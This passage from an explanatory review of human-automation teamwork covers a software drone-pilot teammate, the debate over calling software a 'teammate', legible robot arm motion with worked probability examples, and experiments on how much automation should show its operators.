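The agent predates large language models, and some of its limits clearly reflect that. Its crewmates were told in their instructions that it would probably not recognise "haere" as a misspelling of the waypoint H-area. They were also advised to avoid abbreviations such as "A" for altitude, which could also mean airspeed. A current language model would handle most such messages easily, and its users would not need a template.

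Other problems would remain even if the software pilot's English were perfect. It could understand every message and still leave before the photographer has finished, or change altitude without telling the crew. To avoid this, it has to keep track of what its colleagues are doing and work out what they need next. Failures to respond at all are a third kind of problem, an ordinary reliability fault that can affect any software.

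One problem in the instructions involves both language and common ground. The navigator announces the next waypoint, but before the navigator can give the restrictions for it, the photographer asks for more altitude at the current waypoint. The software pilot might then apply the request to the next waypoint. To interpret this simple request correctly, the pilot has to know which waypoint the photographer is still working on.

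In test runs, the agent scored 889 for piloting when its crewmates were simple programs and 608 when they were people. It could fly the aircraft when messages reached it in a form it could use. The drop could come from the wording or timing of people's messages or from the agent's crashes, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the drone experiment with a language model as pilot, though *Building an LLM-Based Teammate in Minecraft* (2025) describes a setting where researchers could run similar studies. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team Performance* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) covers part of the question by comparing all-human teams with teams in which an AI always held the same control role. As the task got harder, people in the all-human teams talked slightly more, while communication in the teams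 with an AI decreased. This independent result fits the idea that a machine colleague can make a team quieter when it most needs to talk. If the AI took no part in conversation, that would lower the total amount of talk, but it would not explain why communication fell rather than rose as the task got harder.

A language model that speaks up more is not necessarily a better teammate. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), groups solved puzzles with a robot controlled by a language model. One version responded only when addressed, and the other also reacted to what people said to one another. Participants who had used language models before solved the first two puzzles faster, but only with the first version. The researchers suggest that these people had learned to address such systems efficiently, and lost that advantage when the robot also reacted to other conversation. Similarly, a software pilot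 that reported its altitude every five seconds would make it harder for the photographer to notice the update they were waiting for.

### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Cooke's group called its program a "synthetic teammate", and "teammate" has since become a common term outside the laboratory. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a surgeon guiding a robot while an "AI teammate" monitors for complications.

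Critics think calling software a teammate misleads people about what it can do and who is responsible for it. In SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers*, Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan warns that people who treat human-like robots as teammates may misuse them out of emotional attachment, expect them to take responsibility, or misjudge what they are suitable for. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* adds that human-like descriptions oversell a system and help its developers avoid accountability. Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, objects that talk of collaboration credits software with work done by people, many of them poorly treated, and prefers to call the software a tool or an instrument.

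Flathmann, McNeese and Sengupta found experimental evidence that the label affects trust. They had 778 people work online with a commercial language model, presented to some as a tool and to others as a teammate. People who were told it was a teammate trusted it significantly more and wrote to it in a more positive tone. Everyone used the same model, so its abilities cannot explain the extra trust. The researchers see this as a reason to present capable AI as a teammate, but it could equally be a reason for caution, particularly with a system like the drone pilot that sometimes stopped responding.

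Software also cannot take responsibility in the way a human colleague can. When the agent fell silent for a whole mission, the navigator and photographer could do little about it. The people who had built the program, tested it and decided it was ready to join a crew could do more. Listing the program on a score sheet as one of three crew members makes it easier to forget that these people are responsible for it.

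These are good reasons to choose words carefully, but automation still has to be observable and predictable. The photographer has to know that the aircraft will hold its altitude until the picture is taken, whether people call the pilot a teammate, a tool or an autopilot. On flight 006, the autopilot's failure to show what it was doing was dangerous whether or not anyone thought of it as a colleague. Even people who doubt that software can agree to work with others can require it to show what it is about to do.

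Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, call the choice between "tool" and "teammate" "quite sterile" for their work. In *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate*, they propose "sidekick" for something that both does work and helps others do it, and say the metaphor gave them design ideas they would not otherwise have had. Designers must still decide which information the photographer needs on the screen, and when.

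The word "teammate" may matter most for its effect on the solutions that designers consider. One objection in SF Magazine is that it encourages them to imitate people when they could use the particular strengths of computers. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers the term "tele-bots" for devices under human control. In the drone experiments, for example, a human pilot has to type an update to tell the others what he or she has understood. A program could constantly display the list of waypoints, with the speed and altitude it has recorded for each, and mark the one it is flying towards. If it had attached the photographer's request to the wrong target, the photographer could see the error before the aircraft began to climb.

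## Robot arm movements that reveal their goal

A robot arm can show teammates what it will do next without a screen, because people nearby already watch where its hand is going. Engineers can plan reaching movements that show early which object the arm is heading for. In experiments where two objects stood close together, people recognised the target sooner from these movements than from direct ones. However, the movements follow a slightly longer path, and the detour can mislead people when there are more objects on the table.

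### Predictable and legible movements

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that are easy to confuse. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the movement. This sense of predictability is narrower than the one used for joint activity generally, which covers whatever a system will do next.

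Suppose a robot reaches for the right-hand of two cups that are close together. The straight path is the most predictable, but for much of the way it looks almost the same as the straight path to the other cup. If the arm first swings out to the right, an observer who doesn't know the goal will recognise it sooner, though one who already knows it may be slightly surprised by the movement.

The 2013 experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) describes how participants in those experiments watched only the first part of a recorded reaching movement, named the robot's goal and rated their confidence. A movement counted as more legible when people named the right goal earlier and more confidently. Because the participants only watched, the test could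 not show whether legible movement helps people who are working with the robot.

### A model of what the observer infers

The model behind both definitions relies on a principle from psychology, that people expect others to reach their goals efficiently. An observer with this expectation can judge each possible goal by asking how much of a detour the movement would be if that were the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, built a planning method on this idea. It estimates the observer's belief as follows:

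P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

- S is where the hand started, Q is where it is now, and G is one of the possible goals.
- P(G | S→Q) is the probability the observer gives to G after seeing the hand move from S to Q.
- P(G) is the probability the observer gave to G before the movement began.
- C(S→Q) is the cost of the movement so far.
- V(Q, G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G, and V(S, G) is the same from the start.
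- exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.
- Z is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

The planner scores each path by adding up the squared velocity over the whole movement. Lower scores are better, which favours smooth and direct paths. If the hand is still on the lowest-scoring route to G, the ratio of the exponential terms is 1. The larger the detour for someone heading to G, the closer the ratio gets to 0.

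In this example, the distances are invented and a path's cost is its length. Two cups, equally likely to be the goal, each stand 10 units from the hand. Halfway along the straight path to the intended cup, the hand has moved 5 units and is 5 units from that cup and 6 from the other.

- Intended cup: exp(−5 − 5) / exp(−10) = exp(0) = 1
- Other cup: exp(−5 − 6) / exp(−10) = exp(−1) = 0.37
- Probability of the intended cup: 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73

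Now suppose the hand takes a path of 10.5 units that bows away from the other cup. After 5.5 units, it has 5 units left to the intended cup and 7.15 to the other.

- Intended cup: exp(−5.5 − 5) / exp(−10) = exp(−0.5) = 0.61
- Other cup: exp(−5.5 − 7.15) / exp(−10) = exp(−2.65) = 0.07
- Probability of the intended cup: 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.07) = 0.90

Little of the gain comes from the hand having moved half a unit further in the second case. After 5.5 units on the straight path, the probability would be only 0.77.

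A planner for predictable movement looks for the path with the lowest cost. A planner for legible movement looks for the path with the highest legibility score, L:

L = ∫ P(G* | S→Q(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here G* is the robot's actual goal, Q(t) is the hand's position at time t, and f(t) is a weight that is larger early in the movement than late. Both integrals cover the whole movement, so the score is a weighted average of the probability the observer assigns to G*. Early moments count for more because almost any path makes the goal clear by the end.

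The distances in the example put the cups about 4.7 units apart, with the bowed path bending about 1.6 units away from the straight line. With that layout, the score can be approximated from three points on each path, using weights of 3, 2 and 1:

| Point on the path | Weight | Straight | Bowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way | 3 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Halfway | 2 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Three-quarters of the way | 1 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
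| Weighted average | | 0.69 | 0.81 |

In this example, a path 5 per cent longer raises the score from 0.69 to 0.81, and most of the gain comes in the first half.

### Filling tea orders with a robot

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether legible movement helps people who have to act on what they see. Eighteen people from the local community, five of them with a technical background, filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. For each order the robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the participant could start collecting the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins as soon as they recognised which cup it was fetching.

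Each participant worked with three kinds of movement, which the researchers introduced only as "programs". Functional movement reached the cup without hitting anything, but could twist and turn on the way. Predictable movement took an efficient path, and legible movement exaggerated the path to make the goal clearer. All the movements took the same amount of time. The main test was the third of four orders, when the two remaining cups were close together and further from the robot.

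On that order, participants identified the cup in 33 per cent less time with legible movement than with predictable movement, and 17 of the 18 were faster. They took by far the longest with functional movement. On the first order, where the cups stood well apart, legible movement had no advantage over predictable movement.

Participants lost part of this head start before they finished the order. Fifteen of the 18 completed it sooner with legible than with predictable movement, but the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). In the videos, some participants who had already identified the right cup hesitated and looked back at the robot to check.

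Twelve participants preferred the legible program overall. Legible movement did not score significantly higher than predictable movement on the detailed scales for fluency, trust and safety, though both scored higher than functional movement. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other studies in which legible movement improved people's sense of safety, comfort and trust.

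The experiment probably exaggerates the problems of ordinary functional planners, because Dragan and colleagues generated several functional paths for each situation and chose the least legible one. Participants read intentions into the path's twists. Some thought the robot was searching before it chose a cup, and one said it had "tricked me". An arm's movement can therefore mislead people even when its designers didn't mean it to communicate anything.

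Participants also tended to rate the legible movement as more predictable, although it was less efficient. Some even misremembered the efficient path as heading for the wrong cup at first. The researchers suspected that people had mistaken the movement that was easiest to work with for the one they would have expected. In an online follow-up, 16 people thought about the movement they expected and then watched videos of both, without having to infer the goal. This time, about 70 per cent of the choices favoured the predictable movement. Designers who want to know whether people can predict a robot's movements should therefore ask them to do so, because ratings given afterwards may reflect how well the work went.

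### When a detour misleads

With two cups, the formula does not penalize even a very large detour. The movement so far counts equally for both cups, so it cancels out and only the remaining distances matter. The probability for the intended cup would be 0.99 when the hand reached it, and still 0.99 if the hand continued past it, directly away from the other cup. An observer would more likely conclude that the robot was broken or was reaching for something else.

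Dragan and Srinivasa limited how far a path could depart from what people expect, and tested the limit with novice users. Exaggerating movements within this limit made them significantly more legible, but movements that exceeded it confused people and made them significantly less confident that they knew the goal.

Even a modest detour can fail if there is another object on the far side. Suppose a third cup stands to the right of the intended one, at the same distance as the first cup on the left. At the middle of the bowed path, the hand is 4.7 units from the third cup and 5 from the intended one. If all three cups are equally likely at the start, the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to the third cup and 0.40 to the intended one. With the straight path, the intended cup would have had a probability of 0.58. A planner that included all three cups would not choose the bowed path, but a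 robot's camera could miss a cup that the person can see.

How clearly a movement reveals its goal also depends on where the observer is. A sideways curve in the arm's path is clear to someone sitting opposite the robot but may be almost invisible to someone beside it. Goyal and colleagues cite two research groups that plan legible movements around what the person can see.

People may also be paying little attention. Goyal and colleagues use the same kind of model but divide all costs by a number, λ, which is higher for less attentive observers. The cup example used a λ of 1. If λ is 2, the observer gives the correct goal a probability of only 0.75 at the middle of the bowed path, about the same as an attentive observer gives it on the straight path. As λ grows, the observer's inference approaches a pure guess.

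Legible movement also helps little if it shows people something they already know. Goyal and colleagues tested a wheeled robot in a hallway two metres wide, where 45 people walked back and forth while the robot drove towards them. In one condition, its movement emphasised which end of the hallway it was heading for. People passed it no more smoothly than when it signalled nothing, and rated it no more competent. They presumably already knew where it was going and needed to know which side it would pass on.

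When the robot signalled which side it would pass on, it and the participant had room to pass each other at least 1.2 seconds before they were closest, on average, compared with 0.3 seconds without signalling. The robot also did more of the avoiding when it signalled, so this measure can't show how much of the difference came from participants understanding the signal. Participants' ratings of how quickly they could tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly with and without signalling.

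A second group of 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. When the robot signalled a side, they also had room to pass sooner, but they did not rate the robot significantly better for it. A robot's movement can therefore help distracted people without their noticing, and a questionnaire would not show the benefit.

### Showing which goal the robot has inferred

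The robot in the tea experiment had its own goal, but assistive robot arms for people with motor impairments have to infer the user's goal from their joystick movements and then help reach it. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction and the arm moves straight toward one of them, the user can't tell whether the software has inferred the right one. They may keep steering when the robot could finish alone, or notice a wrong inference late.

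In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) planned the robot arm's assistance so that its movement reveals which object the software infers the user wants. Many times a second, the software compares how likely each possible next movement would be if the user wanted that object and if the user wanted the alternative most easily confused with it. It then chooses a movement that brings the arm closer to the inferred object and distinguishes that object from the alternative. A weight sets how much distinguishing the two objects counts in this choice.

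In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two closely spaced targets. The researchers paused each trial halfway and asked participants whether the robot had understood their intention and which target it had inferred. In separate trials, they also collected ratings out of 10.

| Measure | No added legibility | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant said the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
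| Participant named the inferred target | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| How intuitive the robot's behaviour was | 3.9 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| How well they collaborated | 4.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Without added legibility, participants were little more accurate than a coin toss at identifying the robot's target. They found the high-legibility setting more intuitive than the medium one, but it did not improve the average collaboration rating, and some participants found it too assertive.

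Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance reduced their joystick input by 27 per cent and raised the average collaboration rating from 5.3 to 8.2. It also lengthened the task by 12 per cent, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. The tea experiment could not have revealed such a delay, because all its movements took the same time. For someone who finds a joystick tiring, the reduced input is probably worth an extra second, but on a production line it might not be.

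Liu and colleagues chose layouts for both tasks in which direct movements were ambiguous, which suited the method. They do not report recruiting anyone with a motor impairment, and they did not directly test what happens when the software is confident but wrong. As its confidence rises and the hand nears the inferred object, the software reduces the user's share of control from 60 per cent to as little as 20. A clear movement towards the wrong box would help the user notice the mistake, but the user would have less control than before with which to correct it.

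### Adapting without becoming unpredictable

An arm that plans legible movements adapts to its surroundings more than one that always takes the direct path. If someone puts another cup on the table, the arm may reach differently for a cup that nobody has moved. Such adaptation can make a system harder to predict. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) also suggests that the more a system adjusts to its operators' working style, the more reluctant they may be to adjust to the system, because they can't rely on it staying the same.

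The evidence from moving robots is more encouraging. Lasota and Shah concluded in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015) that people respond well to a robot that adapts its movements to theirs, and that this benefits both teamwork and workers' satisfaction. In the hallway study, participants rated robots that chose a passing side in response to the participants' movements as more competent (about 5.7 out of 9) than one that kept to a preselected side (about 5.1).

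That comparison does not settle the question Klein's group raised, because the software preselected the side at random and participants could not have known it in advance. A better test would include a robot that always passes on the side people usually choose. The adaptation was also easy to follow, since the robot had only two options and its movement quickly revealed which one it had chosen. Users would see much less of the change if an arm gradually learned to hand over tools earlier or to stop asking for confirmation.

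One remedy is to limit how far a system can adapt. Klein and colleagues proposed doing this with policies, which are rules that people can change while the system is running, without rewriting its code. A policy sets bounds on what an agent may do, based on people's judgement of its competence in a given situation. They argue that the agent's behaviour becomes more predictable wherever a policy applies, even if it varies within the bounds. The limit on exaggerated arm movements works similarly, and the 2013 tests support it for single movements. Those tests do not show whether bounds also help people keep up with a system that changes over weeks.

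Designers could also let people choose how much the robot exaggerates its movements, then keep that level constant. Some people in the ratings from Liu's group disliked the clearest movements, which suggests that such a setting would be useful. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents software that can vary a reaching movement smoothly from ambiguous to highly legible, but its developers have tested it only on simulated reaching tasks, without human participants.

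The other main remedy is to announce changes. Klein and colleagues give the example of a driver rushing someone to hospital, who switches on the hazard lights to warn others that the car will no longer behave as usual. Other drivers then know to leave more room, even though they can't tell where the car will turn next. A robot arm could similarly use a light or a spoken phrase to warn people that it had just changed its way of working. If the arm worked out of sight, its operator could instead inspect a preview of the movement, as some teams did in the DARPA competition.

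Announcements take up attention, so they are most useful for changes that affect what a teammate should do. A robot should announce that it has switched to a different cup halfway through a reach, but it probably doesn't need to announce that its arm will curve two centimetres further than yesterday. People may also need less explanation of a curved path as they get used to it, though Dragan and colleagues left open whether people who work with a legible robot for long enough come to expect its detours. If they do, a consistent detour would become predictable as well as legible, but one that the planner kept changing would be harder to learn.

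## How much automation should show its operators

A robot arm's movement can reveal which cup it is reaching for, but little else. A screen can show nearly everything a system has recorded, so its designers have to decide what to leave out. In experiments, operators usually make better decisions when a system displays the reasons for its recommendations. Adding forecasts and statements of uncertainty to those reasons helps less reliably and has sometimes made performance worse.

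### Actions, reasons and forecasts

Many of these experiments use the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables*, describes its three levels:

1. The system's current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
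2. The reasons for the action, such as constraints, risks and trade-offs.
3. The results the system expects, how likely they are, and how uncertain it is about them.

Researchers usually add the levels one at a time, comparing the decisions participants make with the first level, then the first two, then all three. In joint activity terms, the first two levels are meant to make the system more observable, and the third to make it more predictable.

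*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) tested the levels on people who directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Participants completed eight missions at each level. In three of the eight, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted.

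At the lowest level, participants saw only the plan, such as searching a certain sector with a boat. The next level added a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic, which showed how factors such as speed and sensor coverage had influenced the recommendation. The highest level also marked what the agent was unsure of, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

According to Bhaskara's review, when the agent was right, participants who could see its reasons accepted its plan 87 per cent of the time, 11 percentage points more often than those who saw only the plan. Showing information about uncertainty as well raised the figure to 89 per cent, which was not a significant increase. The agent was right in five of each set of eight missions, so showing its reasons led to about one more correct acceptance in every 16 missions.

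Measuring how often operators accept good advice is not enough, because an operator who accepted every recommendation would score 100 per cent and still choose the wrong plan in three missions out of eight. Researchers call this misplaced reliance, and they check for it by also counting how often people reject bad advice. Mercado and colleagues report that overall performance rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. Trust also rose, but Bhaskara notes that it did so only when the display included uncertainty. Because the agent is wrong so often, greater trust helps only if people still catch its mistakes.

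### Where extra information stopped helping

The favourable result did not hold everywhere. Stowers and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, used a similar task and added forecasts before uncertainty. Selkowitz and colleagues had people monitor an autonomous member of an infantry squad and answer questions about it. In experiments by Wright and colleagues, an agent advised participants whether to change a convoy's route. The results, as Bhaskara's review and the abstract by Stowers's group give them, differ even where the studies added similar information:

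| Experiment | Added on top of the reasons | What the addition did |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Uncertainty | No significant gain in accepting good advice; higher trust |
| Stowers and colleagues | Forecasts, then uncertainty | Better performance with uncertainty, but lower ratings for usability |
| Selkowitz and colleagues | Forecasts, then uncertainty | Forecasts and reasons improved awareness of the situation; the benefit disappeared when uncertainty was included |
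| Wright and colleagues | The age of the report behind the advice | No more correct decisions to accept or reject advice |

The convoy experiment suggests how adding accurate information can make an operator's job harder. At the middle level, the agent recommended a new route because of dense fog. At the highest level, it added that the report of fog was one hour old. This gave the operator reason to wonder whether the fog had lifted, but no way to tell from the display. The researchers thought the extra line had created ambiguity. Bhaskara lists this experiment and an earlier one by Wright's group among the cases where added information made some aspect of performance worse.

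Wright's group studied complacency, the tendency to go along with automation without checking it properly, including in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017). Showing the automation's reasons should reduce complacency by giving operators something to check. But an operator who can't resolve a conflict on the screen may find it easiest to follow the machine's recommendation, so a fuller display could also increase misplaced reliance.

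Operators who supervise several machines have more information to take in, because each machine adds its own reasons and forecasts. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) reports that, in earlier research, coarse information often harms performance, trust and awareness of the situation, while detailed information typically takes more mental effort.

### Nuclear control rooms

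Most participants in the military experiments made decisions in short, artificial missions. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) studied licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant.

In their first two experiments, the displays showed the activity of automation that acts on individual parts of the plant. This included controllers, protections, and interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions hold. The automatic valve in the leaking tank example is also this kind of automation. The crews performed better when they could see what the automation was doing.

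In the third experiment, software took over executing operating procedures, and separate displays showed what it was doing. The earlier benefits did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that designers should be cautious about applying what works for a valve or a controller to software that acts more like another operator.

One possible reason is that the crew can read a controller's activity from a mark beside the pump or tank it controls. To follow an automated procedure, they have to keep track of the software's place in the sequence, the reason for each step and the plant's response. If this information is on a separate display, they must also look away from the plant to find it. The experiments changed both the type of automation and its display, so they can't show which made the difference.

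The same researchers do not think every automatic system should display its workings. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) distinguishes "seeing-into" transparency, where operators can watch what the automation does, from "seeing-through" transparency, where the automation stays out of sight and operators feel they are working directly on the task. The paper cites a 2009 control-room experiment to show that seeing-into transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main work.

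Their example of successful seeing-through design is electronic stability control in cars, which corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year. Boeing took a similar approach with MCAS on the 737 MAX, with disastrous results. The comparison suggests that designers should consider what happens when the automation fails or reaches its limit. Drivers do not normally have to take over a skid correction halfway through, whereas pilots had to recognise and counter what MCAS was doing. Hiding the automation's actions is easier to justify when nobody will have to take over from it.

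Skraaning and colleagues also suggest that when software is too complex to display in full, operators could see a simplified account of a decision, enough to judge whether it is reasonable. They compare this to a translucent box, between a glass box and a black one, but they had not found an established method for designing one.

### What operators like and what helps them

Asking operators which display they prefer is quicker than measuring how well they work with it. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues describe a NASA study in which four airline dispatchers and two pilots monitored up to 30 aircraft from a simulated ground station. When an aircraft had to divert because of weather, a mechanical fault or a sick passenger, software ranked the available airports.

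Each participant worked for 50 minutes with a basic version and 50 minutes with an enhanced one. The enhanced version showed how each airport compared on factors such as distance and medical facilities, and how much weight each factor carried. The operator could change these weights and run the comparison again. In one example with a medical emergency, the software ranked Cheyenne above Denver. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but Cheyenne's airport was only three nautical miles from a trauma centre. An operator who thought flying time mattered more could give it more weight.

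All six participants preferred the enhanced version. On a scale where 1 meant a strong preference for the basic version and 9 for the enhanced one, their average was 8.5. Their ratings of the software after each session were less decisive:

| Statement (1 = lowest, 9 = highest) | Basic | Enhanced | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the diversions they chose were appropriate | 6.33 | 7.83 | 0.01 |
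| The software's recommendations were acceptable | 5.33 | 6.67 | 0.12 |
| They would rely on a recommendation without hesitation | 5.17 | 5.67 | 0.41 |

Only the difference in confidence was statistically significant, and with six participants the study could have missed quite large effects. More importantly, none of these ratings measures whether the participants chose better airports. Confidence can rise because decisions have improved, or because a table of factors makes the same decisions seem better justified. Brandt and colleagues published the behavioural results separately.

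The two versions in the study also differed in more than the amount of information they showed. The enhanced version had adjustable weights and an electronic checklist that divided tasks between the operator and the software, so participants may have liked the added control or convenience as much as the transparency. One praised the display for providing both an explanation and a way to change the weights. The basic version also gave some reasons for the recommended airport.

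In the experiment by Stowers and colleagues, participants found the display less usable when it included uncertainty, but they performed better and relied more on its key parts. An uncertain forecast is less pleasant to work with than a definite one, but it may lead people to check things they would otherwise have accepted. If the designers had gone by the usability ratings alone, they would have removed the information that helped.

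Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested whether letting people choose how much a decision aid shows them helps them use it when controlling uncrewed vehicles. Greater transparency helped people use the automation more accurately, but letting them set the level gave no further improvement over a fixed setting. Operators may not know which information would help them, and deciding what to display is itself a small task. Designers could still offer the choice for comfort, but they would also need to find a good default.

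### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from inconsistent labels. "High transparency" meant showing uncertainty in one experiment, predicted fuel use in another and the age of a report in a third. Skraaning and colleagues found that researchers using the three-level model had put similar information at different levels, sometimes within a single display. They also criticised the experiments for lacking a baseline condition, and judged the evidence too inconsistent to validate the model.

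Adding levels one on top of another also makes results harder to interpret. The third level always comes with the first two, so a poor result might mean that forecasts are unhelpful or merely that the screen has become crowded. Chen and colleagues thought an operator with little time might need only the proposed action and its expected result, without the reasons, but an experiment that always adds reasons before forecasts cannot test that combination.

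The benefits of transparency also depend on the operator's job. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 experiments and found a general trend in favour of transparency. It was most promising when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised its work, where it improved situation awareness and performance without adding to mental workload. Results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had integrated the information into the main display.

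This fits the nuclear results, since the benefit disappeared when the software had its own displays. It also helps explain the success of Mercado and colleagues. Their operators had to choose between two plans, and the agent's mistakes came from information it had not considered. A list of the factors the agent had weighed could help an operator notice that it had left out the commander's latest wishes. The list would be much less useful to someone who only had to watch a vehicle follow its route.

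### A rover in a damaged nuclear plant

Display experiments need a working system and people to operate it, so they often come too late to influence the system's basic design. *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination* (IJtsma and Hargis, 2026) instead uses a simulation to estimate how much information an operator and a robot would have to exchange. The simulation represents how this demand changes over time, which the tables used in Coactive Design do not.

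They model a rover and its remote operator as the rover drives through debris in a nuclear plant after an earthquake. They represent the work as a graph of points joined by arrows. Twelve points are functions, which are things somebody does. The other 17 are resources, most of which are pieces of information. An arrow from a resource to a function means the function needs the resource, and an arrow the other way means the function produces or updates it.

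Part of the graph forms a chain. Taking a picture requires a camera angle and produces an image. Locating obstacles requires the image and updates the obstacle map. Planning a route requires the map and produces a path, which the rover uses to select its next waypoint. When the rover drives there, its position changes, and the earlier picture no longer shows what lies ahead.

The graph also includes the work of coordination. The operator has to monitor, predict and redirect the rover's activity, and these tasks correspond to observability, predictability and directability. Treating them as separate functions makes it harder for a designer to assume that supervision takes no effort.

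The rover drives, selects waypoints and takes pictures, and the operator aims the camera. Either can plan the path, locate obstacles or work out the rover's position and orientation. To compare ways of dividing these three jobs, IJtsma and Hargis use modularity, a measure of how much the links in a network stay within groups. Under the usual definition, it is the share of links inside the groups minus the share expected by chance. If two equally connected groups have 7 of 10 links inside them, and chance would give 5, modularity is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. If only 4 are inside, it is −0.1. A low value means many links run between the operator and the rover, so the two have more to coordinate.

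| Division of work | Modularity |
|---|---|
| Roles that match the network's natural clusters exactly | 0.285 |
| Operator locates the rover and the obstacles; rover plans the path | 0.082 |
| Operator does all three jobs | 0.082 |
| Operator plans the path; rover locates itself and the obstacles | −0.163 |

The last arrangement scores worst, although leaving measurement to the machine and judgement to the person sounds sensible. The operator must plan from information that the rover keeps updating, and the rover must drive along a path that the operator keeps revising. Letting the operator do all three jobs scores much better but is not necessarily easy, because modularity describes the links between the two parties and not how much work each has to do. The operators who drove rescue robots by hand had few software decisions to follow and were still overloaded.

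### How old a plan can safely be

In the second part of the model, IJtsma and Hargis set a maximum age for the information on each arrow leading to a function. Before a function runs, the simulation checks the age of all the information the function needs and refreshes whatever is too old. If the rover has reached a waypoint and its path is 25 seconds old when the limit is 20, the simulation must plan a new path before the rover can select its next waypoint. If the obstacle map is also out of date, someone has to update it first, and the same rule applies to any information the map depends on.

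They varied how old the path could be when the rover selected a waypoint, and the look-ahead distance, or how far ahead the operator and rover could detect obstacles and plan. Combining fifteen age limits with nine distances, from 2.5 to 20 metres, gave 135 runs. In the article, the age limits range from 0 to 70 seconds, but in its supplement the range starts at 10 seconds, and one of the illustrated runs uses 100.

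In each run, the simulation counted how often one party used information that the other had last updated. It also recorded whether the rover entered an area of debris. A real rover would have a safety system to prevent this, but in the model, entering debris marks the point where coordination has failed.

A simplified calculation shows why the two settings depend on each other. Suppose a rover travels at 0.2 metres per second along a 60-metre route, and each plan is good for exactly the distance the operator can see. These numbers are invented. A plan for distance *D* at speed *v* runs out after *D*/*v* seconds:

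| Look-ahead distance | Plan runs out after | Fewest plans needed for the route |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 12.5 s | 24 |
| 5 m | 25 s | 12 |
| 10 m | 50 s | 6 |
| 20 m | 100 s | 3 |

If the age limit is 35 seconds, the rover can travel up to 7 metres on one plan. This is safe with a look-ahead of 10 metres, but with only 5 metres the rover drives the last 2 metres over ground that nobody has checked. If the limit is 5 seconds, the operator has to make 60 plans during the five-minute drive, and with a 20-metre look-ahead 57 of them are unnecessary.

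The full simulation had the same two kinds of failure. When the path was allowed to get too old for the look-ahead distance, the rover entered unsafe zones. When the limit was stricter than necessary, the rover stayed safe, but it and the operator exchanged information that didn't affect the result. The smallest number of exchanges that keeps the rover safe falls as the look-ahead distance grows. In one run that IJtsma and Hargis illustrate, the rover stayed safe only if the path was no more than 35 seconds old. In another, with a look-ahead of 15 metres, a limit of 100 seconds was enough.

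In the simplified example, extending the view from 2.5 to 5 metres saves 12 plans, while extending it from 10 to 20 metres saves only three. A better sensor or a raised camera would therefore relieve the operator most where smoke or rubble restricts the view. IJtsma and Hargis also expect the heaviest coordination demands there. They advise designers to extend the look-ahead distance where possible and give operators extra support elsewhere.

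### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated operator and rover carry out every function instantly and without mistakes. IJtsma and Hargis chose this so that any difficulty would come from the structure of the work. They argue that a strategy that is difficult under these conditions will certainly be difficult in reality. But a strategy that works in the model may still leave a real operator no time to think.

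Delays could change the comparison a lot. If the rover in the simplified example waited 10 seconds for each plan, 24 plans would add four minutes to a five-minute drive, while three would add half a minute. But a plan for 20 metres of rubble probably takes longer to make than one for 2.5 metres. The researchers acknowledge that longer plans take more mental effort, which a count of exchanges does not measure.

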